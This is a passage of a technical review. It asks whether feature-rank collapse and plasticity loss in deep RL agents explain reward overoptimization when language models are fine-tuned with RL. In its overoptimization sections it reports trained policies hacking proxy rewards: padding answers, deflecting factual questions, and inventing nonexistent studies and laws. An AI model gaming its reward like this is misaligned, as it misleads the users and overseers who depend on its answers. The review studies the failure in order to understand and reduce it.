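# Representational collapse in RL fine-tuning and its link to reward overoptimization

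## Reward overoptimization and four things called collapse

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have documented two ways it fails, mostly in separate literatures. In deep RL, where neural networks learn to play video games or move simulated bodies, a network's internal description of its inputs often shrinks to a few directions, and the network loses much of its ability to learn. In language models trained with RL, the score often keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has stalled or begun to fall. The first failure might cause the second, or both might follow from a common cause, such as hard optimization toward a narrow target. They might also have little to do with each other, because a pretrained language model differs too much from a network that learns a game from scratch. Few authors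 have argued for any of these possibilities at length, and the relevant papers use words like "collapse" for several different quantities.

### How RL fine-tuning works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further in post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning toward what people like, and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where a program can check the result. RL from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. RL fine-tuning covers both RLHF and RLVR.

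In each round of training, the language model, known as the policy, receives a batch of prompts and samples one or more answers to each. In RLHF, each answer gets a reward from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one. In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a match with a known final answer or unit tests. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples from the changed policy, so the training data shift as the policy does.

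Most RLHF set-ups also charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before RL began. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference does. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs about 2.3β. Raising β keeps the policy closer to home.

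Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several small gradient steps on each batch and clips the incentive to move an output's probability far from its value when the batch was sampled. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict rewards. *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) describes this comparison as subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of eight answers to an algebra problem pass the check, each passing answer gets about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

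### When the score rises and the quality falls

RL fine-tuning maximizes a score, called the proxy reward, that stands in for the quality we want, called the true reward. A reward model's score approximates what people would prefer. A match with the answer key approximates sound reasoning, but it gives a lucky guess the same score as a proof. Reward overoptimization occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. It usually takes the form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward through a flaw in it, such as padding answers because the reward model favours length.

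Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true reward throughout training, which would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

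The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, peaked, and then declined. For RL, the gold curve fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_init).

Here π_init is the policy before RL, R is the gain in gold reward over that policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient). Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The constant α sets how much gold reward each unit of distance adds early on, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger proxy models left α about the same and lowered β, which moves the peak to a larger d. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL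 as the smaller one. As Gao and colleagues point out, the formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold reward would rise less than the proxy, but it would still rise whenever the proxy did. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to distribution shift, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on and the proxy no longer tracks the true reward. This account involves only outputs and their scores, not the policy's hidden layers. Anyone who holds that shrinking features cause overoptimization has to show that they explain something that distance and the proxy's errors do not.

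In the same experiments, a KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but left its value at any given KL unchanged, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and the final gold reward was clearly lower as a result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula also fits methods outside RL that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard, the formula's error was half that of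 a quadratic curve in KL.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the square root in the curve from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A policy at divergence K from a base policy that ignores reward can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K). The preference data impose a second ceiling. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log 2M), or less if only some of the answers suit the prompt. So the gain grows like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, and raising the KL budget much beyond log M adds no gain and risks overoptimization. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted very well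 (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The tests used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, but no RL training.

The rise-then-fall shape is one of several possibilities. An imperfect proxy need not cause any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks the answers correctly. The same paper cites an analysis of inference-time methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), where the possible curves include steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

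Actual RL runs vary too. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps with a light KL penalty, and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gold reward mostly levelled off rather than falling; in one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. They credit the KL penalty for this. An exploratory run with a looser penalty showed a small decline (0.067 standard deviations). A plateau is not overoptimization by the strict definition, but there was still plenty of reward hacking. Policies trained against one of the two proxies learned to deflect, leaving 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before RL. Policies trained against the other proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of probes,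 up from 83% and 95% before RL.

A GRPO run on legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026) went much worse. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 0.500 to 0.333. The KL at step 45 was still below 0.01, so quality can evidently fall a lot while the KL is small. Eighty-four questions is a small sample, but a comparison on 320 questions at the end of training leaves little doubt about the decline. Accuracy was 0.43 lower than before RL, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A rising proxy reward doesn't by itself show that quality has fallen, so a study linking overoptimization to a model's features has to track the true reward alongside those features.

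### Feature rank, update rank, output diversity and plasticity

A network's features are the vectors of activations that its inputs produce in a chosen hidden layer, usually the last. Feature rank is the number of directions these vectors effectively use across many inputs, and its meaning depends a good deal on which inputs are chosen. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) study PPO agents in Atari games and simulated robots, using the states that the agent has just visited as inputs. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) run a language model on many text sequences and keep the final layer's vector for the last token of each. Tang and Yang compute a rank across the tokens of a single answer, which measures how varied one text looks inside the model but not how well the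 model keeps different prompts apart.

Representational collapse is a large fall in feature rank across inputs, so that different inputs get nearly identical or collinear vectors. The output layer can then barely distinguish them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) call this aliasing in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A moderate fall can be harmless or even useful. Kumar and colleagues note that rank also declines in supervised learning, where the decline usually helps the network generalize.

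Update rank is the rank of the difference between a weight matrix before and after training, so computing it requires no inputs. A low update rank means that training changed the matrix along only a few directions, which implies little about features. Adding a rank-one change to a matrix of rank 1,000 leaves a rank of at least 999, so a network can keep its features spread out after a very low-rank update, although a large enough rank-one change can make a single direction dominate. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters to save memory, which caps the update rank by design. A paper that reports low-rank updates in RL fine-tuning has therefore not reported representational collapse.

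Output diversity is how much a policy's sampled answers differ, usually across many answers to the same prompt. Common measures are the entropy of the policy's probabilities, the number of distinct answers, and pass@k, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in k attempts. Li and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing 512 answers per problem and computing the chance that a random k of them include a correct one. Pass@k can reveal differences that average accuracy misses. For example, a policy that solves every problem on half of its attempts and a policy that always solves half of the problems but never the rest both score 0.5 on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the first reaches 0.996 and the second stays at 0.5. When entropy falls to near zero, called entropy collapse, the policy gives almost the same answer every time. This is fine if the answer is right, but otherwise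 RL has no different answers to compare it with.

Representational collapse can occur without a loss of output diversity, as it did in the agents that Moalla and colleagues studied. When nearly all units in the last hidden layer had gone silent, the output depended only on a constant bias term. The policy then chose its actions almost uniformly at random, with the same probabilities in every state, so its entropy was high even though its features carried no information. A language model could in principle lose output diversity without representational collapse, if it had rich features that distinguished every prompt but gave a single near-certain answer to each.

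Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets within a fixed training budget. To measure it, researchers copy the network during training, train the copy on a new task for a set number of steps, and record the remaining error. Moalla and colleagues collect the situations a freshly initialized network encounters and the outputs it gives, then train the copy to imitate those outputs. They call the remaining error capacity loss, and it is higher when plasticity is lower. Capacity loss can rise while the agent still performs well at its original task, because the test measures how well the network can learn a new one. Feature rank and output diversity don't measure plasticity directly, even when they decline with it.

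### Three measures of feature rank

Feature rank has several definitions, and most of what follows uses one of three. Each starts from the variance of the features along their principal directions, sorted from largest to smallest. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the total variance along each direction.

- RankMe is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
- Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest, or 1/p₁.
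- Approximate rank at 99% is the smallest number of directions whose shares add up to more than 0.99.

With four directions the numbers are easy to check by hand:

| Variance shares | RankMe | Stable rank | Approximate rank at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 4 |
| 0.96, 0.034, 0.003, 0.003 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 2 |

If training takes a model from the first row to the second, stable rank and RankMe show a near-total collapse, but the approximate rank does not change because the first three directions hold only 98% of the variance. From the second row to the third, the approximate rank halves and stable rank hardly changes. Two papers on the same model could therefore disagree about whether its features had collapsed without either being wrong.

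Small differences in convention add to the confusion. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the measure under that name to judge image models without labels, computes the shares from singular values. Li and colleagues use variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. On the table's second row, the original version gives 2.58, while the version using variances gives 1.34. There are also two 99% rules. Moalla and colleagues add up variances, while Kumar and colleagues add up singular values and call the result effective rank. For variance shares of 0.985, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.002, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 4. Li and colleagues also assume that the average feature vector has already been subtracted, which the other two definitions do not. Without this step, a large component common to all inputs counts as a direction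 and can dominate the result.

Moalla and colleagues tracked several measures and report that their absolute values differ significantly, though their changes over training often correlate. This gives some support for relying on trends within one run, but not for comparing numbers across papers. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

Li and colleagues removed the ten largest-variance directions from the features of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, and its accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed, from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.155. Stable rank depends only on the largest direction's share of the variance, so it reflects very little of what mattered in that test. I would read a fall in stable rank, on its own, as evidence that one direction has grown, but not that the model has lost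 anything.

### An earlier meaning of representational collapse

The phrase "representational collapse" already had another meaning in fine-tuning research. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) defined it as the degradation of a pretrained model's generalizable representations during fine-tuning. They studied supervised fine-tuning, not RL, and measured how useful the representations were for other tasks rather than their rank. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text-encoding model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then froze the model and trained a single linear layer on top of it for each of six other language tasks. Features from standard fine-tuning did worse on these tasks than features from methods that discourage changes to the representation.

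Aghajanyan and colleagues also describe the phenomenon as a wide range of information collapsing into the smaller set that the immediate task needs, which is close to the intuition behind rank measures. But rank does not always track this loss. A model can lose what other tasks require and fill the same number of directions with detail about the new task, so its rank holds steady while its features degrade in the sense of the 2020 paper. It can also concentrate most of its variance in one direction and keep everything useful in the low-variance directions, where a linear layer can still find it. Telling these cases apart requires testing the model on the other tasks as well as computing the rank.

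## Rank collapse and lost plasticity in deep RL agents

Most of the evidence that RL can shrink a network's features comes from agents that play Atari games or move simulated bodies. Many of these agents learn a value function, a network that takes a state (the current situation) and an action and predicts the total future reward, discounting later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest predicted value. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same event many times. Studies usually test DQN, an early agent of this kind.

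The value network can be trained to predict the rewards that actually followed each action, called Monte Carlo returns, but this means waiting for the game to play out. Most agents instead use bootstrapping, where the training target is the reward just received plus γ times the network's own prediction for the next state, usually taken from a slightly outdated copy called the target network. If the agent has just scored 1 point, the prediction for the next state is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. The targets therefore change as the network's predictions change.

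### How bootstrapping shrinks feature rank

Kumar and colleagues found that value networks with many parameters come to behave like networks with few, and called this implicit under-parameterization. They trained DQN on fixed logs of Atari play (offline RL) and tracked effective rank, their 99% measure of feature rank. The rank rose or held steady early in training and then dropped, often to between 20 and 100 of the 512 available directions. Four times as much data did not prevent the drop. When the agent gathered its own data, more gradient updates per step of play made the rank fall sooner and lowered the scores.

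Their explanation starts with gradient descent's tendency to strengthen directions that are already strong. They analyse a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by N weight matrices in sequence with no nonlinearity between them. A direction with singular value σ in the feature layer changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/(N−1)) times the slope of the loss along that direction. For the same slope, a direction ten times as strong as another changes ten times as fast with three layers and about 32 times as fast with five. The network therefore fits its targets mostly with a few strong directions. Supervised learning has the same tendency, but its targets stay fixed, so any detail that only the weak directions could capture still shows up as error.

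With bootstrapping, that error can disappear without the network ever learning the detail. The next targets come from the network's current predictions, which lack whatever the weak directions failed to fit. The network can match these targets with fewer directions, so its predictions lose more detail with each round. The rewards and the environment's transitions put some detail back, but close to convergence the targets nearly equal the current predictions. Kumar and colleagues prove that rank then falls because nothing offsets the decline. The proof assumes that each round of training settles on a compromise between low error and low rank, which simplifies what gradient descent does.

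Their control experiments also suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. Rank did not collapse when the network trained on Monte Carlo returns, or when it trained directly on the optimal values in a gridworld small enough to compute them. It still collapsed when the network only evaluated a fixed policy, and even when the researchers re-initialized the network before each round of fitting. Re-initializing removes any damage stored in the weights, so in that experiment the damage must have passed through the targets.

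In the gridworld, a linear readout from the features fitted the optimal values worse as rank fell. To test whether raising the rank would help, Kumar and colleagues penalized the difference between the squares of the features' largest and smallest singular values. With this penalty, DQN trained offline on small datasets improved on all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data, improved on 11 of 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. Among agents that gathered their own data, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, had a median gain of 20.6%, but DQN itself had a median loss of 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the penalty treats a symptom without fixing the root cause.

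### Losing the ability to learn

Feature rank is an indirect guide to whether a network can still learn. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly, as the error that remains after a fixed budget of training on a new target function f:

C = E_f E_x[(g_θ′(x) − f(x))²],

where g_θ′ is the network after that training and the averages run over target functions and inputs. The targets are the outputs of randomly initialized networks, not the agent's own bootstrapped targets, and for good reason. In a game that almost never gives a reward, a network that can only output zero would fit its own targets perfectly.

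Small networks that had to fit 30 such functions in succession on 1,000 images of handwritten digits did worse on the later ones, while networks with about a million parameters did better. To measure capacity loss in Atari agents, Lyle and colleagues loaded checkpoints from three algorithms and trained each for 50,000 steps on random targets. In most games, later checkpoints were on average only "modestly worse" at fitting these targets.

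Lyle and colleagues also measured feature rank as the number of singular values above a fixed threshold, so features that shrink toward zero count as collapsed. Rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, while the ability to fit new targets declined in games with frequent rewards as well. So an agent can lose some plasticity without a clear fall in rank. Among games where Rainbow fell short of human play, agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, and agents with high rank tended to score higher. One agent on a sparse-reward version of Pong began to learn only after its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues infer that an agent needs enough rank to make progress, but that rank alone does not ensure it. The evidence that rank is necessary is mostly correlational.

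A struggling agent also collects poor data, which could explain its failure without any damage to the network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous control, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent performed badly with nine updates per step. But when they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized copy, the copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the original network had become unable to learn from them.

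Nikishin and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme test, they let SAC collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

Resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer can improve performance, and when it does, it shows that something in the network was at fault, because the data and the learning rule stay the same. It doesn't show what was at fault, since a reset removes large weights, inactive units and old optimizer statistics all at once. Periodic resets raised the average score from 0.380 to 0.478 on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with little training data, and SAC's average from 501 to 656 on a suite of control tasks. (Both averages leave out the best and worst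 quarters of the runs.) In a task where SAC already did well, resets didn't help much. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) say in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that resets may also help agents explore, and that later research has largely turned from early overfitting to more measurable explanations.

### Dormant units and long training runs

Inactive units are one such explanation. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score neuron i in a layer of H neurons by its average activation relative to the layer:

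sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|).

A neuron's score is its average activation divided by the layer's average, so the scores in a layer average 1. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer of four neurons with average activations of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer average is 1, so only the last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0, only neurons that never activate are dormant.

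Sokar and colleagues found that the share of silent, or dormant, neurons rose steadily as DQN trained, and that neurons that became dormant mostly stayed that way. Removing them did not change the agent's performance. But when a network with many dormant neurons was trained to imitate a good agent, it got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. The two networks differed in more than dormancy, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. Stronger evidence is that re-initializing dormant neurons improved scores, while re-initializing random or highly active neurons caused performance to collapse.

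The longest experiments are in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks in which a network must tell two kinds of object apart. All the tasks are about equally hard, so a decline in accuracy reflects a decline in learning ability. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they were close to or below the level of a linear model. In a separate test, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time, and ended 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100.

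Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF, to make a simulated ant walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units went dormant, what they call its stable rank dropped markedly, and its weights kept growing. An agent can lose plasticity even when its environment never changes, because its own behaviour still changes the data it sees. Moalla and colleagues also found rank collapse in PPO agents, and proposed a penalty on feature drift called Proximal Feature Optimization.

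### Proposed causes and the tests of each

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of these failures: moving targets, heavy reuse of old data, growing weights and activations, dead units, and stale optimizer statistics. Experiments have isolated the effects of moving targets and heavy reuse fairly well. Most of the evidence for the other three comes from testing remedies, which often change several things at once.

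Sokar and colleagues tested whether moving targets make neurons go dormant. When they trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they reshuffled the labels at intervals, it rose, with a jump at each shuffle. Dormancy also rose in offline RL, where the data are fixed but the bootstrapped targets change, and it fell when they used fixed random targets on the same data. At least in these settings, moving targets matter more than changing inputs, but the broader question is not settled. Klein and colleagues cite an argument by Elsayed and Mahmood that a network can handle changed labels by adjusting its output layer, whereas changed inputs may force it to relearn its features.

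The replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step of play, is the main control on data reuse. Kumar and colleagues found that raising it worsened rank collapse, and Sokar and colleagues found that raising it left more neurons dormant. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of four to compensate helped, but many neurons still went dormant. Klein and colleagues argue that heavy reuse worsens plasticity loss but is unlikely to be its main cause, because a standard agent also loses plasticity at an ordinary replay ratio in games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders.

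Large weights can make the loss surface sharper and push units into ranges where they barely respond to their input. Dohare and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which pulls weights toward zero, and their image classifiers kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On the ant task, the same kind of penalty reduced the collapse but made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Klein and colleagues describe a related mechanism in networks that predict large numbers, as value networks do when an agent improves. The network often builds the large average into its weights instead of its bias term, so a few singular values become very large, and even one such value is enough to lower stable rank.

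It's less clear that dormant neurons cause plasticity loss. Changing the activation function only mildly reduced dormancy in Sokar and colleagues' tests. Wider networks had about the same percentage of dormant neurons as narrow ones and performed only slightly better. Klein and colleagues regard dormancy as a sign of reduced expressivity, but leave open whether it causes plasticity loss.

Stale optimizer statistics can do damage by making updates too large when the training targets shift. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average keeps 90% of its value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%. If a gradient that has long been 1 jumps to 10, then ten steps later the first average has risen to about 6.9, but the square root of the second is only about 1.4, so the update is nearly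 five times its normal size. If both averages decay at the same rate, the ratio can never exceed 1. Dohare and colleagues found that a specially tuned Adam substantially improved PPO's performance on the ant task, though performance still declined over successive changes of friction. Stale statistics therefore seem to account for only part of that collapse.

### Is low rank a driver or a symptom?

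Klein and colleagues report that Gulcehre and colleagues (2022), in a large study of offline RL, found a less consistent link between effective rank and performance than we would expect if low rank caused poor performance. The link depended on choices such as the learning rate and the activation function, which can affect both. However, agents whose rank collapsed to a very small value reliably underfitted and performed poorly at the end of training. Moderate differences in rank may therefore mean little, even where an extreme collapse is a bad sign. Rank also correlated strongly with the number of dead units, but the study did not establish which caused which.

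An experiment by Lyle and colleagues in 2022 also counts against a simple causal explanation. They had developed a penalty that keeps a network able to reproduce outputs from its initial state. The penalty tended to raise feature rank and greatly improved play in Montezuma's Revenge. To test whether it worked by giving the output layer more directions to use, they attached the features of a random, untrained network to an ordinary agent's features and trained the output layer on both. Performance barely changed, so the penalty's benefit must have come from its effect on how the earlier layers learn, not just from extra directions for the output layer.

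Kumar and colleagues' rank penalty gives the best evidence that rank collapse causes poor performance, since it acts directly on the features and produced large gains in offline RL. But the penalty works partly by holding down the largest singular value, which also limits feature growth, and the gains could have come from that instead. A test that raised rank while holding feature norms constant would distinguish the two explanations.

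Klein and colleagues also draw on two later papers led by Clare Lyle, from 2023 and 2024, which tie plasticity loss to several distinct mechanisms, including sharp loss surfaces, growing weights, large targets and units that have lost their nonlinearity. Fixing one mechanism can leave the others in place. In one comparison the survey reports, an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss made an Atari agent's loss surface much less sharp, but periodic resets gave higher scores while leaving the surface sharper than the optimizer did. Combined remedies often work better than single ones, but a remedy can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, helps greatly on a simulated dog but hurts performance on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

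The survey says researchers don't yet know whether rank collapse causes plasticity loss or results from it. Its diagram, presented as a hypothesis, places rank collapse late in the causal chain: moving targets and large errors destabilize the gradients, the weights grow, and then units saturate and rank falls. The survey proposes weight norms, gradient norms and the sharpness of the loss as standard measurements. It leaves out feature rank and dormancy, which it describes as downstream of problems that the other measures capture better. The diagram and the choice of measurements both suggest that low rank is a symptom.

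### Gradient scores and policy noise

Dormancy scores can misidentify which neurons have stopped learning. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average activation in a neuron's score with the average size of the loss gradient that reaches it. A neuron with a low gradient score receives little signal to change, whatever its output. In simple networks, resetting neurons by either score worked about equally well. In BRO-net, a larger design with residual connections and layer normalization, resets based on activations failed to restore learning on three simulated-dog tasks. The activation score missed many neurons with small gradients and selected others that were still learning.

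Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activations can be an unreliable measure of dormancy. Residual connections add several paths together, so the activation after the sum doesn't show what each path contributed. Normalization rescales a whole layer and hides differences between its neurons. With activation functions other than ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, a neuron can output a value near zero without being inactive. Transformer language models typically have all three features, so low dormancy in such a model would be weak evidence that it can still learn. Gradient scores are also limited, because a neuron with a small gradient isn't changing much on the current data but might still change on new data.

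Policy noise may offer a different explanation for the PPO results. In continuous control, PPO usually samples each action a from a bell curve centred on the network's output μ, with a standard deviation σ that training also adjusts. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradients and the sharpness of the loss grow as σ shrinks and the agent explores less. The logarithm of an action's probability contains the term −(a − μ)²/(2σ²), whose derivative with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Sampled actions typically lie about σ away from μ, so the gradient grows like 1/σ, while the sharpness grows like 1/σ². Halving σ roughly doubles the gradients and quadruples the sharpness, which can make a previously safe step size unstable. The approximate rank of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives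 with respect to the weights, also collapses, but this rank describes the loss surface rather than the network's features.

Measurements on a simulated robot arm matched these predictions. The researchers then repeated Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment with changing friction, using 100 random seeds, and recorded σ. In standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, while the L2 penalty kept σ higher. When they trained PPO without the penalty but forced σ to follow its values from the L2 run, it performed about as well as with the penalty. Much of the apparent benefit of small weights may therefore have come from continued exploration. Shrinking the learning rate in line with σ² also prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

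Grieco and colleagues also dispute the ranking of remedies. Dohare and colleagues had found that continual backpropagation, which keeps re-initializing little-used units, performed best when combined with a light L2 penalty. When Grieco and colleagues tested the final policies with the noise switched off, this combination scored 20% below the L2 penalty alone. Their further claim that σ alone can fully explain why such techniques work is too strong as a general claim, because the matched-σ test covers one remedy on one benchmark, and Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers lost plasticity without any policy noise. Within PPO for continuous control, however, σ is a serious confounder, and earlier comparisons that didn't track it may have credited the wrong mechanism. A language model picks from a list of tokens and has no σ. The closest counterpart is the entropy of its policy, and Grieco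 and colleagues leave the effect of entropy in other RL methods to future work.

### Collapse without reward hacking

In nearly all of these RL benchmarks, the proxy reward that the agent trains on is the same or very nearly the same as the true reward that researchers use to judge it. The simulated ant earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for large actions, and Dohare and colleagues report the total per episode as their main measure of performance. Atari agents train on the game's points, sometimes clipped to a fixed range, and researchers compare them by score.

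Reward overoptimization requires a gap between the reward a model trains on and the performance that reward is meant to measure. When the simulated ant's network collapses, the ant stops walking and its reward falls, so it is failing at the task rather than hacking the reward. In an overoptimized language model, the proxy reward is still rising. An explanation connecting the two failures has to show how a network could keep raising its training reward while losing features or plasticity.

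## The view that collapse causes overoptimization

A network that loses features could still raise its training reward if losing them made its behaviour harder to control. On this view, the features of different prompts become nearly collinear, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to many others. The limits that PPO and GRPO place on policy change then stop working, because they apply to each sampled token separately and cannot stop changes caused by updates on other prompts. The policy starts to give kinds of answer that were not in the reward model's training data, where a high proxy reward no longer means high quality.

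No paper makes the whole argument. Moalla and colleagues argue that collinear features make PPO's limits fail, but they study agents in games and simulated robots and don't discuss reward hacking. The argument's final step comes from Gao and colleagues' account of distribution shift. Other papers test parts of the argument in language models and image generators, but none measures feature rank and reward hacking together.

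### How PPO limits policy change

PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes over it, called epochs. For each action a in state s, it estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It also tracks the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. Training maximizes

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)],

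where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with positive advantage starts at probability 0.5. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat from there on. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.4.

On the flat part the gradient is zero, so this sample no longer changes the probability. If updates on other samples raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, clipping does not undo the change. The method therefore works as a trust region only if an update on one state has little effect on the policy at other states. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

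### Rank collapse in PPO agents

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games for 100 million steps each, and on four simulated robots (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper) for 5 million. For each robot, they tried two activation functions. The policy and the value function had separate networks, with 512 units in the last hidden layer for Atari and 64 for the robots. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

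The researchers mainly varied the number of epochs per batch. More epochs mean more gradient steps on the same data, much like a higher replay ratio in DQN. For Atari, they tried the standard 4 epochs as well as 6 and 8, and for the robots, the standard 10 as well as 15 and 20. They preferred varying epochs to varying the clip range, ε, because changing ε sped up or delayed collapse with no consistent pattern.

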